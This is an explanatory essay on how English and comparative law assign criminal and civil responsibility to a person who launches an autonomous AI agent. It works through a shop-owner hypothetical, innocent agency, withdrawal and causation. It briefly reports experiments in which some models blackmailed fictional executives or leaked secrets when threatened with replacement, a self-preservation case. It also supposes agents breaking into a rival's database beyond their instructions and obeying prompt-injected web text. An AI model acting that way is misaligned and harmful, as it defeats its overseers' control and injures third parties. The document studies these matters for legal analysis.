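# Assigning responsibility to the person who launches an autonomous AI agent

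## What it means to launch an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or an email account, with little human supervision. People and businesses use agents to book travel, write software, deal with customers and buy goods. The launcher is the person or organisation that sets an agent to work. Launchers set the goal but rarely specify the steps, and sometimes a step breaks the law or injures someone. Lawyers then have to decide whether the launcher is responsible for conduct that the launcher did not order or see.

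England assigns responsibility for what an AI agent does under general rules on crime and civil wrongs, many of them older than computing. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that established principles are sufficient and that AI needs no legal framework of its own, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). The taskforce's statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only private law, not crime, and only harms that nobody inflicted deliberately. The Law Commission, the public body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, was less confident a year earlier. Its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) says that legal systems made for humans and companies might not apply equally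 well to AI.

### From instruction to action

A goal stated in ordinary words leaves nearly everything open. In the Law Commission's example, a person tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into parts (a destination, a room, transport, a budget), then makes the bookings through a web browser and downloads the boarding passes. A shop owner who types "double my sales this month" gives an agent a vaguer goal, with a target and a deadline but no indication of which means are acceptable.

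Next the owner gives the agent access to an email account, a payment card and some logins. Without access, a model can only produce text. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) gives the example of a trip from Paris to London, for which a chatbot would name the best train and an agent would buy the ticket. With a card and logins, an agent can also fill in forms, write to strangers and pay them. A web browser alone lets it reach most of the internet, including the rival shop's website, which may be more access than the owner realises.

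The model receives the owner's sentence along with a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that accompanies every request. The developer, meaning whoever built the model or the agent software, wrote that prompt and has already trained safeguards into the model. Krook describes the agent as sitting inside a nest of instructions from two or more people. In the holiday case, the system prompt might tell the model to check that the request is legal. That check would do little in the shop case, because wanting to double sales is legal.

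The model then makes a plan, uses a tool, takes in the result and revises the plan, repeating this loop until the task ends or someone stops it. Web pages, incoming emails and messages from other agents all enter the loop, so text written by someone the owner has never met may shape later actions. Krook lists several ways in which an agent can depart from its instructions: misalignment (the system in effect pursues something other than what people intended), prompt injection (a third party plants instructions in material the agent will read), false information generated by the model itself, and plain error.

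Such departures have occurred in experiments. The Law Commission cites tests that the developer Anthropic ran on 16 models in 2025. The researchers put each model in a fictitious company, gave it simple business tasks and let it send emails and see sensitive information. They then told it that the company would replace it, or changed the company's aims so that they clashed with the model's assigned goal. Some models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked secrets to fictional competitors, even when expressly told not to. Because the researchers built in the conflict, the tests show that such conduct is possible but provide little evidence of how common it is. The abstract by Seán Boddy and his co-authors, in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), opens with a case from outside the laboratory, an attack by autonomous agents on Hugging Face, a platform for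 sharing AI models.

At some point the launcher stops watching, and nothing marks when this happens. The launcher might approve the first dozen emails, find no problems, and let the rest go out unread. The Law Commission calls this automation complacency, where an operator starts to assume that a system is infallible and monitors it less as it improves and requires less from its operator. The launcher's last deliberate act may therefore come hundreds of steps before the harm.

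### Who is involved

The launcher and the developer are usually different people. A bystander is neither, and encounters the agent only through its effects, like the rival shop or the customers on the rival's list. "Deployer" can mean two things. The Law Commission uses "deployment" both for a company making a finished system available to the public and for a business using a system itself, as a healthcare company might with a diagnostic tool. A deployer in the first sense is an intermediary between the developer and the launcher. Some statutes and bills use the word in the second sense, in which the deployer is the launcher.

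"Developer" can also refer to several firms. One may gather the training data, another train the model, a third adapt it to a particular trade and a fourth write the software around it, possibly in four different countries. Or one firm may do all of this and then use the agent on its own accounts, which makes it the developer, deployer and launcher. A shop owner who builds an agent on somebody else's model is in much the same position on a smaller scale.

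These labels matter because different parties share control of a system. In the Law Commission's healthcare example, the provider can stop using the diagnostic tool at any time but had little say in its design, while the firm that prepared the data never meets a patient but may have influenced the system heavily. The shop owner is like the healthcare provider, able to switch the agent off but not to retrain it.

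### Crimes and civil wrongs

To convict someone, a prosecutor normally has to prove both an actus reus and a mens rea. The actus reus is the outward part of the offence, meaning the conduct, the circumstances and, for some crimes, a result. The mens rea is the state of mind, typically intention, knowledge or recklessness (unreasonably taking a risk one is aware of). In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the philosopher Antony Duff gives the example of a visitor who knocks over a Ming vase. The visitor is guilty of criminal damage only if they broke the vase by a voluntary act and either meant to break it or realised they might. A visitor who was merely careless deserves blame but has not committed that crime. For some offences, called strict-liability offences, Parliament has dropped the mental requirement for at least one outward element.

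An agent can separate the outward conduct of a crime from the state of mind. Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in England under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and an agent that gets into a rival's customer database without permission appears to carry out the outward conduct. Yet the owner's only voluntary act was the launch, which was lawful in itself. The Law Commission is clear that the knowledge that matters is the relevant person's, not the AI system's. American criminal lawyers start from the same two elements, and Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* locates mens rea at the time of the act. If the launch is the act, the owner's guilt depends on what they had in mind while typing a one-sentence instruction.

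Where a crime or civil claim depends on a result, the prosecutor or claimant must also show that the defendant caused it. The Law Commission describes two stages: whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and whether it was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of that conduct. A defendant may also argue that an intervening event broke the chain of causation. The first stage is rarely difficult to prove against a launcher, because without the launch there would have been no emails. It is harder to prove when a claimant blames a particular decision in the model's training, because even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a given output.

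Criminal and civil cases differ in purpose and procedure. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction condemns the defendant as a wrongdoer and usually leads to punishment. In a civil case, the injured person sues, commonly for money, and must prove the claim only on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). Many civil claims do not require a guilty mind. Negligence, for example, requires only that the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. Duff observes in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* that civil courts may be less concerned with condemning anyone than with deciding who should bear the cost. The same launch can lead to both kinds of case, and an owner whom a jury acquits may still have to pay the rival.

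### Answerable and liable

People often use "responsible" to mean either answerable or liable, and Duff's work is the standard guide to separating the two. An answerable person is obliged to account for what happened, whether or not blame or punishment follows, while a liable person is open to a legal consequence, such as punishment or an order to pay damages. Leverick (2009), reviewing Duff's book on the subject in *R.A. Duff, 'Answering for Crime'*, calls the distinction simple but crucial.

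In Duff's example, a driver admits to having hit a parked car. The car's owner should not blame the driver straight away but can fairly expect an explanation, and can criticise a driver who shrugs and walks off. The driver might have swerved to avoid a small boy, which would justify the damage, or the steering might have failed on a well-maintained car, which would excuse it. Either reply accepts that the driver did the damage and explains why blame should not follow. If the driver swerved for a snail, or had neglected the steering for years, the explanation fails and the blame stands. Someone who replies instead that Jones was driving denies having anything to answer for.

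Duff argues that in ordinary moral life people must answer for harm as soon as they have caused it, even by a faultless accident. In a criminal court, defendants normally have nothing to answer until the prosecution has proved both the criminal act (actus reus) and the required mental state (mens rea). Only then do they need to raise a defence such as duress. Parliament sometimes lowers this threshold. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, the prosecution need prove only that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food, and the shopkeeper can then escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable precautions. Duff describes this as strict answerability without strict liability.

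He also ties what people answer for afterwards to what they were responsible for beforehand. An English court can convict the parent of a truant because getting the child to school was already the parent's job. If it was likewise the shop owner's job to keep the agent within the law while it ran, "the agent did it" is at best an excuse, like the failed steering. If it wasn't, "the agent did it" is closer to saying that Jones was driving.

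### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

Jones, however, can answer for himself. An AI system has no legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. The word "agent" is misleading because in law an agent is someone who acts for another person under an agreed authority. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026), Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland argues that "AI agent" is a technological label and not an accurate legal description, because such systems cannot give legal assent, hold property or bear responsibility. Duff's account of the criminal trial raises another obstacle to prosecuting an AI system, since it requires that a defendant be able to understand the charge as an accusation of wrongdoing and have some grasp of what would count as an answer to it.

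Legislatures could change the first of these facts by giving AI systems legal personality. Companies already have it, and the Law Commission notes that temples in India and a river in New Zealand have some form of it too. The change might supply a defendant, but it might also let developers use the AI system to avoid liability themselves. Argentina's government has gone furthest, with a bill for "non-human corporations". ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) quotes experts who fear that the bill would turn the country into a laboratory of impunity. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that even this bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. The bill had not become law by late September.

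For now, a court must hold a person or a company responsible for harm an agent causes, or hold nobody responsible. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible under existing rules. Whether agents create such gaps is disputed.

### The shop owner in five versions

In every version of the shop case, the owner tells the agent to double sales this month and gives it an email account, a payment card and logins. Nobody mentions the rival. The agent enters the rival's customer database and writes to the customers. The versions differ only in the owner's state of mind or in how the act came about.

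- Variant A: the owner wanted this to happen. Does it matter that the owner never said so, and that software did the breaking in?
- Variant B: the possibility never crossed the owner's mind. Can starting the agent be enough to make the owner answer for something the owner never pictured?
- Variant C: the owner had read warnings that agents sometimes do this kind of thing, and went ahead. How specific must a warning be before ignoring it counts as recklessness?
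- Variant D: the agent started a second agent, a subagent, to do part of the task, and the subagent entered the database. Does responsibility pass through a step that the owner may not have known about?
- Variant E: a stranger had planted text on a web page, and the agent followed it as an instruction. Must the stranger answer in the owner's place, or alongside the owner?

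## Innocent agency: acting through someone who is not to blame

In variant A, the shop owner wanted the break-in and software carried it out. English judges have dealt with similar crimes since the sixteenth century, when the intermediary was an unwitting person, such as a wife who did not know that the apple she held was poisoned. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who commits a crime through a blameless person is its perpetrator. Lawyers dispute whether a program can take the blameless person's place, but for most crimes the answer does not change the legal position of a launcher who wanted the crime.

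### Perpetrator or accessory

A person who talks someone else into a crime is normally an accessory. According to Lanham (1980), *Accomplices, Principals and Causation*, the dominant view is that an accessory cannot be guilty unless the perpetrator is guilty too, even if the perpetrator carried out the criminal act (the actus reus). If this rule were applied strictly, anyone who sent poison by an unsuspecting servant would go free, because the servant, lacking a guilty mind, would have committed no crime.

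If the servant did not know about the poison, judges treated the sender as the killer. A seventeenth-century report gave the reason: otherwise "a man should be murdered and there should be no principal". If the servant did know, the servant is the murderer and the sender is only an accessory. The High Court of Australia discussed the doctrine at length in *Pinkstone v The Queen* (2004), a drug case, where two of the judges called it a "rule of necessity", an eighteenth-century phrase.

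Whether a defendant is called a perpetrator or an accessory rarely affects the sentence in England, where a court can punish both alike. The label matters when nobody else is guilty, as when the only intermediary is software. Krook writes that a user who orders an AI agent to commit a crime would be liable as an accessory before the fact or for conspiracy. Neither fits a user acting alone, because an accessory needs a guilty perpetrator and a conspirator needs another person to agree with. Such a user can be guilty of the full crime only as the perpetrator.

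Two English scholars debated in 1992 whether the doctrine is needed. Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, held that the doctrine does not make the instigator an accessory to the innocent person's non-crime, and wanted more attention to causation. Alldridge (1992), in *Common Sense Innocent Agency and Causation*, replied that the law of complicity already covers situations involving complicity. That reply does not help with software, because complicity requires a second person.

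Under the Law Commission's 1972 definition, which the Australian judges found useful, a person acts through an innocent agent by intentionally bringing about the outward elements of an offence, wholly or partly, through someone who lacks the required fault or the capacity to commit crimes. The Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007) proposed a statutory version, under which the defendant must use the other person, intend to cause the conduct, actually cause it, and have whatever fault the offence requires. Parliament has not enacted it, so the doctrine remains judge-made.

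A person can be blameless because they are insane, too young, or unaware of the facts. An airline that flies a sealed box of drugs is innocent because it doesn't know what is inside. It has a contract with the sender but no authority to act in the sender's name, and two of the judges in *Pinkstone* thought the word "agent" only caused confusion and preferred "instrument". McCullagh makes much the same objection to the term "AI agent".

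An intermediary can also be acting for someone else. In Sydney, Pinkstone gave the airline Ansett a box of methylamphetamine for a man in Perth. Police officers in Ansett uniforms took over at the Perth counter, and one of them gave the man the box. Ansett's carriage of the box counted as Pinkstone's act. Two of the judges held that the officer's handover did not, because the officer was working for the police, even though the box reached the person Pinkstone intended. The court upheld the conviction because the local statute defined "supply" to include sending.

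### Three English cases

In *Rex v Saunders and Archer*, from the 1570s, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, intending to kill her. She passed it to their daughter, who ate it and died. The court held Saunders guilty of murdering the daughter, though he had not meant to harm her. The wife was innocent because she did not know about the poison. Archer, who had advised Saunders and supplied the poison, was not an accessory to the daughter's murder because he had agreed only to help kill the wife.

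Two rules together make Saunders guilty. Innocent agency treats his wife's act as his own, and transferred malice carries his intention to kill from the intended victim to the actual one. Transferred malice applies only when the intended and actual crimes are of the same kind. If the shop owner wanted the agent to copy a customer list and it blackmailed the rival instead, wanting the list would not make the owner guilty of blackmail.

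*R v Michael* (1840), which Lanham cites among the authorities on innocent agents, involved a less direct chain of events. Catherine Michael wanted her baby dead, so she gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a solution of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse decided that the baby did not need it and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. Some days later the nurse's five-year-old son gave the baby a large dose, and the baby died. The judges upheld Michael's conviction for murder.

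Of the three cases, *Michael* is the closest to the case of an AI agent. The person Michael chose failed to act, and the death came through a child and at a time she had not chosen. She was still responsible, because she had started the events intending to cause that death. By the same reasoning, to be responsible, the owner in variant A need not have known which database the agent would enter or how.

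The third case concerned rape. According to Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*, Leak told his wife that she was going to let his friend Cogan have sex with her, and she sobbed throughout. Cogan said he believed that she consented. The jury convicted Cogan because his belief was unreasonable, and convicted Leak of aiding and abetting him. The Court of Appeal then quashed Cogan's conviction, since the House of Lords had just ruled that an honest belief in consent was a defence even if unreasonable. Parliament has since changed that rule. Krook wrongly writes that Cogan was never charged. Leak's appeal was difficult because the man he had supposedly helped was now innocent.

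In *Regina v Cogan and Another*, the court still upheld Leak's conviction. It reasoned that he had persuaded Cogan "to use his body as the instrument for the necessary physical act", and that Cogan's own lack of guilty intention was irrelevant. Lanham finds three grounds in the judgment: causation, innocent agency, and aiding and abetting. Because the conviction was for aiding and abetting, *Cogan* is weaker authority for innocent agency than its language suggests.

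### The same rule in other systems

American federal law states the rule broadly. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as a principal if doing the act directly would be a federal offence. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, is more specific. Section 2.06(2)(a) covers someone who, with the culpability the offence requires, causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in the conduct.

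Section 25 of the German criminal code treats as a perpetrator anyone who commits an offence personally or "through another". Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, covers crimes committed "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". The court has drawn on German theory in this area. Under both systems, a leader who commits crimes through a hierarchy of obedient subordinates can be a perpetrator even though the subordinates are guilty too, whereas an English court would normally treat the leader as an accessory.

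These texts differ on whether the intermediary must be a person, which hardly mattered while every intermediary was human. The Model Penal Code and the Rome Statute both require a person, and "another" in the German code naturally means one. The American federal provision requires only that the defendant cause an act to be done, so its wording is the easiest of the four to apply to software.

### Innocent agent or tool

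In 2010 Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal lawyer, made the best-known attempt to fit AI into the doctrine. He set out three models of criminal liability for offences involving AI and called the first "perpetration-via-another". In this model, the AI system is an innocent agent, comparable to a small child, because it can carry out the outward conduct of a crime but cannot have mens rea. The perpetrator is the programmer or user who acted through it. In one of his examples, a programmer writes software that makes a factory robot burn down the factory at night. In another, an owner orders a household robot to attack any intruder.

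In Hallevy's examples of his first model, perpetration-via-another, the programmer and the owner both wanted the offence. He used his other models for cases in which a system commits an offence that nobody planned. Writers who cite perpetration-via-another as a general solution to AI crime therefore claim more for it than he did.

On the rival view, a program is a tool, so no intermediary is needed. A burglar who opens a window with a crowbar does not commit burglary through the crowbar. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, applies this view to the Rome Statute, writing that an AI system "is not being used 'like an instrument'; it *is* an instrument." Several scholars would instead treat an AI system as the innocent "other person", and Coco accepts that the words "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible" might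 at first appear to support them. But he objects that an AI system is not a person, at least not yet.

The text favours Coco's reading, because there must still be another person, even though the disputed phrase means that person need not be responsible. Coco would therefore treat the human as a direct perpetrator. In one of his scenarios, a cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that the system will strike civilians. Assuming that the corruption counts as an attack, Coco compares it to pulling a trigger. He adds that the label matters little, because the human is a perpetrator on either view. Hallevy took a similar position, comparing a system used in this way to a burglar's screwdriver.

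Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that tort law expects either a simple tool under someone's control or a person who can be liable, and that modern AI is neither. They suggest that courts examine how a system pursues goals, makes predictions and guards against harm, and use this evidence to trace fault to the humans behind it. This may work well against a developer, who made many of the choices behind that behavior. The evidence is weaker against a launcher who typed one sentence, because the way an agent pursues a sales target reveals little about what the shop owner who set it had in mind.

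Mukherjee and Chang are right that an agent differs from a crowbar, which does not choose which window to break. But the older cases never required the defendant to choose every detail. Ansett decided how to move Pinkstone's box, and a five-year-old decided how much laudanum to pour. If a launcher intended the crime, the software's freedom over the details is a poor reason to acquit. Treating the software as a tool is the simpler way to explain a conviction, and it avoids calling software a person for this purpose alone.

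### Where the choice changes the result

Whether an AI agent is classed as an innocent agent or a tool can affect what state of mind must be proved. Under the Law Commission's definition, a person acting through an innocent agent must intentionally cause the outward elements of the offence, while a person using a tool needs only the mens rea of the offence itself. Suppose an agent steers a delivery robot through a neighbour's window, and the owner had realised this might happen but had not wanted it. Criminal damage can be committed recklessly, so the owner could be convicted if the agent is treated as a tool, but not under the strict definition of innocent agency. The Model Penal Code reduces this difference by requiring only the culpability needed for the offence, even when a person acts through an innocent agent.

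Both approaches are hard to apply to some crimes because they are defined as something the offender does in person. Lanham contrasts murder, theft and burglary, which people can easily commit through others, with crimes involving sexual intercourse. In *R v Bourne* (1952), a husband forced his wife into a sexual act with an animal. The court convicted him as a secondary party rather than treating him as having committed the act through her. Bigamy and perjury raise the same difficulty, since the bigamist has to go through the ceremony and the perjurer has to be sworn.

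A human intermediary can supply a characteristic that an offence requires and the instigator lacks. When the court decided *Cogan*, English law still presumed that a husband could not rape his wife, but that did not protect a husband who procured the act through another man. The Law Commission's 2007 scheme would have gone further, making a defendant liable through an innocent agent even for offences that require a characteristic the defendant does not have. Software has no body, marital status or licence, so a launcher who acts only through software cannot commit an offence restricted to licence holders, for example, unless the launcher holds a licence.

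The two views also differ on the intermediary's knowledge. A servant who discovers the poison and serves the meal anyway becomes the murderer. An AI agent might produce text stating that the rival's database is private and then enter the database anyway. If courts took the comparison with a person literally, the owner's lawyer could argue that the agent "knew" and was therefore no longer innocent. This argument doesn't arise on the tool view, and it should fail on the other view too, because an agent without criminal capacity remains innocent whatever it appears to know.

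Innocent agency can also affect where a trial takes place. In *R v Brisac and Scott* (1803), conspirators posted false payment vouchers to naval officials in Middlesex, and the court held that they could stand trial there because the innocent people who delivered the vouchers were their instruments. In *Pinkstone*, Ansett unloaded the box at Perth, which helped to place the offence in Western Australia. An AI agent's actions can similarly take effect on a server far from the launcher. If the AI agent is merely a tool, a prosecutor has to rely on where the launcher typed, where the effects occurred, or a statute that settles where the trial can take place.

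### The missing state of mind

Whichever label a court prefers, it settles only whose act the break-in was. The prosecution must still prove the launcher's own mens rea.

For variant A, the label hardly matters under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function, intending to secure access to a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person need not have a particular computer or data in mind. Launching an agent causes a computer to perform a function, so an owner who launches one to break into some competitor's records appears to commit the offence directly, possibly before the agent has found a competitor's website.

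The owner's silence about the rival makes this harder to prove but is not a defence. A prosecutor would look for other evidence of what the owner wanted, such as earlier conversations with the agent or a message to a colleague. An instruction to double sales does not by itself show that the owner wanted a crime committed, since most people who give that instruction would be satisfied with a lawful method such as better advertising.

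In variant B, the owner never considered the possibility of a break-in, so the owner lacked the intention and knowledge that section 1 requires, and innocent agency cannot supply them. At trial, Pinkstone claimed that he thought the box contained jewellery. If the jury had believed him, his use of Ansett would not have made him guilty, because neither he nor the carrier would have known what was in the box. The jury did not believe him, but the owner in variant B is in the position he claimed to be in.

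Krook reaches the same conclusion about a user whose agent commits a crime that the user did not intend, and calls the result a responsibility gap. Lanham's article contains a further reason not to apply the doctrine in such cases. He argues that someone who is doing what another person does not want cannot properly be that person's agent or instrument. An AI agent that breaks the law for an owner who would have forbidden it is closer to that case than to the airline carrying the box. Variant C falls between the two, and whether ignoring a warning is enough depends on the rules about recklessness.

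### Changing one's mind after the launch

An owner might want the break-in at launch but change their mind an hour later. In *White v Ridley* (1978), which Kirby J recounts in his dissent in *Pinkstone*, the High Court of Australia considered a smuggler in that position. White arranged for an airline to carry a box with cannabis hidden inside from Singapore to Australia. The airline didn't know about the cannabis. After arriving in Australia, White began to suspect that he was under surveillance and tried to stop the box from leaving Singapore. The box arrived anyway, and a court convicted him of importing the cannabis.

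The airline was White's innocent instrument, so the importation was his act unless his change of mind altered that. The majority of the High Court decided the case by asking whether he had done all that was reasonably necessary to stop the importation. An unsuccessful attempt was not enough, and his conviction stood.

Cases about human accomplices start from a more lenient rule. The report of *Saunders* gives the example of a man who orders a killing, then repents and expressly tells the killer not to do it. If the killer goes ahead, the man is not an accessory, because he countermanded his order. He would still be an accessory if he had repented only privately. Australian federal law has a similar requirement. *11.2 Complicity and common purpose*, a guide to the federal criminal code from the Attorney-General's Department, refers to a "timely and effective withdrawal".

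Withdrawing takes more once the crime is under way. In *Regina v Becerra and Cooper*, Becerra gave Cooper a knife to use if anyone might identify them. He then said "Come on, let's go" and left through a window before Cooper killed a man. The Court of Appeal held that withdrawing at that stage required something vastly more effective. The same court said in *Regina v Robinson* (2000) that a person who initiated a crime can withdraw only in exceptional circumstances, and that those carrying it out must have a chance to stop.

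That reasoning assumes a listener who understands that the plan is criminal and can choose to abandon it. Neither an airline with a sealed box nor a program is such a listener. A launcher is therefore more like White than like the repentant man in *Saunders*. The test should be whether the launcher took steps that were reasonable and sufficient to stop the agent.

Closing a laptop does not stop an agent that runs on a remote server, and legally it counts for little more than a private change of mind. Typing "stop" may work, but the agent might not process the message until its current step ends, and the data may be gone by then. The owner can usually also cancel the agent's logins, block the payment card, ask the provider to end the session and warn the rival. White, by contrast, had to rely on people in another country to intercept a box. An owner who could have cut off the agent's access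 within a minute would struggle to show that a typed message was all that was reasonably necessary.

Even a countermand that works perfectly can come too late to avoid liability. White had a chance to withdraw because importation was not complete until the drug reached Australia. Under a statute that punished sending, like the one in *Pinkstone*, he would have had far less time. If the owner in variant A committed the section 1 offence at launch, shutting down the agent before it reaches the database cannot undo that offence. It might still prevent further offences and persuade a judge to impose a lighter sentence.

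The owner in variant B has no criminal plan to withdraw from, but may discover partway through that the agent is inside the rival's system. Coco suggests that a user who has a duty to stop an AI system, realises that it is causing unlawful results and deliberately leaves it running could be a perpetrator by omission. The House of Lords found a duty of this kind in *R v Miller* (1983). Miller, a squatter, fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The court upheld his arson conviction because he had created the danger, become aware of it and done nothing about it.

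A court could reason in the same way about an agent that is deleting a rival's files. Applying *Miller* to unauthorised access is harder, because the section 1 offence depends on what the person intended and knew when they caused the computer to perform the function. A prosecutor would have to argue that an owner who knowingly leaves the agent running is still causing it to act. Both arguments require the owner to have noticed what the agent was doing, and an owner who stopped reading its emails after the first dozen may not have.

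## When a later act breaks the chain of causation

A launcher may also deny causing the harm by arguing that a later act by the agent or another person was the real cause. Lawyers call a later act with this effect a *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for "new intervening act". The argument is most useful against criminal charges and civil claims that depend on a result, such as property damage or a death. It does little for the owner in variant A, because that offence may have been complete at the launch.

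### Factual and legal causes

Launching an agent will nearly always pass the but-for test of factual causation, but so will many other events. *R v Wallace* (2018) concerned a woman who threw acid at her former partner. The Court of Appeal observed that the two having met would also pass the test, but nobody would call their meeting the cause of his injuries.

Legal causation is narrower than factual causation. The defendant's conduct must have contributed more than minimally to the result, though it need not be the only cause or even the main one. In an older case that the judges discussed, a soldier stabbed another with a bayonet. The men carrying the victim to the medical hut dropped him twice, and the staff there gave him the wrong treatment. The stabbing was still a legal cause of his death because the wound was still "operating" when he died. It would have stopped being a legal cause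 only if the later events had been so overwhelming that the wound was merely part of the history.

Judges also distinguish conduct that sets the stage for a harm from conduct that is instrumental in bringing it about. The landlord who rents the owner a shop sets the stage for whatever the agent does from there, as does the company that supplies the electricity. A launch is harder to dismiss as setting the stage, because it starts the activity that does the damage and gives it a goal. But the Supreme Court has described causation as heavily dependent on context, and no formula determines which kind of conduct a launch is.

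### Free, deliberate and informed acts

The best-known rule on intervening acts comes from *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and the jurist Tony Honoré. They wrote that "the free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. The rule applies only if the second person intends to exploit the situation the first created and is not acting in concert with the first.

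The House of Lords applied this rule in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). According to a case note, *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a man told Kennedy he wanted "a bit to make him sleep". Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to the man, who injected himself and died soon afterwards. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the Lords quashed the conviction. They held that a supplier is "never" guilty of manslaughter when "a fully informed and responsible adult" freely takes the drug and dies. Although supplying the heroin was a crime, the injection was the man's own act.

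The Court of Appeal's *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026) sets out the reasoning behind that answer. Judges generally treat informed adults of sound mind as able to decide for themselves how to act. The Lords quoted the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who wrote that persuading someone, however effectively, does not cause them to act in the sense that putting a kettle on a stove causes the water to boil. The Lords recognised exceptions for children, vulnerable people and those not fully responsible for their actions, and for cases of duress, necessity, deception and mistake.

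*Field* concerned how much a person must know for a choice to be informed. Benjamin Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, and persuaded him to change his will. Farquhar later died after drinking strong whisky that Field had supplied, with a prescribed sedative also in his body. In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld Field's murder conviction because his hidden wish for Farquhar's death had changed the nature of what Farquhar was doing. In April 2026 a different panel of the court quashed the conviction because Farquhar had known he was drinking whisky, and there was no evidence that his decision depended on what Field might do if Farquhar got into difficulty. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the Crown's appeal, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*. It held that *Kennedy* is still good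 law, and that a supplier's secret intention to kill does not by itself make the drinker's decision uninformed. Field now faces a retrial.

Even a sane, informed adult's choice does not always count as free. In *R v Pagett* (1983), Pagett held Gail Kinchen, a 16-year-old he had abducted, in front of him on a dark staircase and fired a shotgun at two police officers. They instinctively fired back and killed her. Pagett was guilty of manslaughter because he had caused the officers' response, which was reasonable self-defence and part of their duty. The Court of Appeal held that their act would have broken the chain only if it had been "so independent of the act of the accused" that it alone counted as the legal cause.

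An AI agent fits neither case well. Kennedy gave another adult an opportunity and left the decision to him, while Pagett gave the officers little choice. An agent faces no threat and has no legal duty to perform, but it acts only because the person who launched it gave it a task.

### The puzzle

Suppose that the agent in the shop case gets into the rival's database and corrupts the records. The difficulty arises in four steps.

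1. The records would be intact if the owner had not launched the agent.
2. The agent corrupted them by a step that the owner neither ordered nor knew about.
3. If that step counts as a free, deliberate and informed act, it breaks the chain, and the owner did not legally cause the damage. The developer's contribution came earlier still, so the break protects the developer too. Nobody can prosecute or sue the agent, so nobody answers.
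4. If the step does not count as such an act, it is one more effect of the launch, like the flight of a bullet after someone pulls a trigger. The owner may then have caused everything the agent goes on to do, however bizarre.

*Kennedy* also left nobody guilty of causing the death. The Lords could accept that because the man who died had himself chosen to take the drug. The rival in the shop case has made no choice, so it is much harder to defend holding nobody responsible.

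### Why the agent's choice does not break the chain

The word "autonomous" has two meanings here. Engineers call a system autonomous when it operates without supervision. The judges in *Kennedy* called adults autonomous because adults are entitled to make their own decisions and must bear responsibility for them. An AI agent is autonomous only in the engineers' sense, so it falls outside the rule about free, deliberate and informed acts, much as a young child does. In *R v Michael*, Catherine Michael was guilty of murder even though the five-year-old who gave the baby laudanum chose to do it.

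Legal causation has never been a purely physical inquiry, which answers the objection that whether the agent caused the damage should not depend on whether a court can punish it. Williams wrote that a voluntary act starts a new chain "within the doctrine of responsibility", and the Court of Appeal accepted in *Wallace* that policy and value judgments enter into any assessment of causation. The rule in *Kennedy* protects an earlier actor because somebody else has taken the decision and can answer for it. That reason is missing when the later decision came from software.

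Mukherjee and Chang see a greater obstacle, arguing that an agent's independent decisions obscure the causal link between a general instruction and a specific harm, and can make the human act too remote to support liability. Their example comes from American copyright law, which requires a volitional act of copying. Few other claims have that requirement, so the example does not show that launching an agent is generally too remote from the harm to support liability.

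Krook traces the term "responsibility gap" to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that manufacturers cannot fairly be held responsible for learning machines whose behaviour they cannot predict. Krook extends the problem to users, who may be unable to predict what an agent will do with their prompt. Unpredictability counts seriously in a launcher's favour, but it is different from autonomy. A firework, for example, is unpredictable but makes no choices. Courts already deal with unpredictable results by asking what was foreseeable, and they can do the same with agents.

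### Limits on what the launcher has caused

Foreseeability also limits what the launcher counts as having caused. In *Wallace*, the Court of Appeal quoted a summary of the rules from a leading textbook, *Smith and Hogan's Criminal Law*. Under that summary, a third party's act that was not free, deliberate and informed breaks the chain only if it was not reasonably foreseeable. The summary is about people, so a court would have to extend the rule to software, but the extension is small.

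The conduct has to be quite extraordinary. In *R v Roberts* (1971), a driver made advances to a young woman in his car and tried to take off her coat, and she jumped out while the car was moving. He was liable for her injuries because a reasonable person could have foreseen that she might try to escape. The result would have been different if she had done something so "daft" that no reasonable person could be expected to foresee it. What Roberts himself foresaw did not matter. (The House of Lords separated ordinary from extraordinary events in a similar way in *Empress Car*, a pollution case about a strict-liability offence.)

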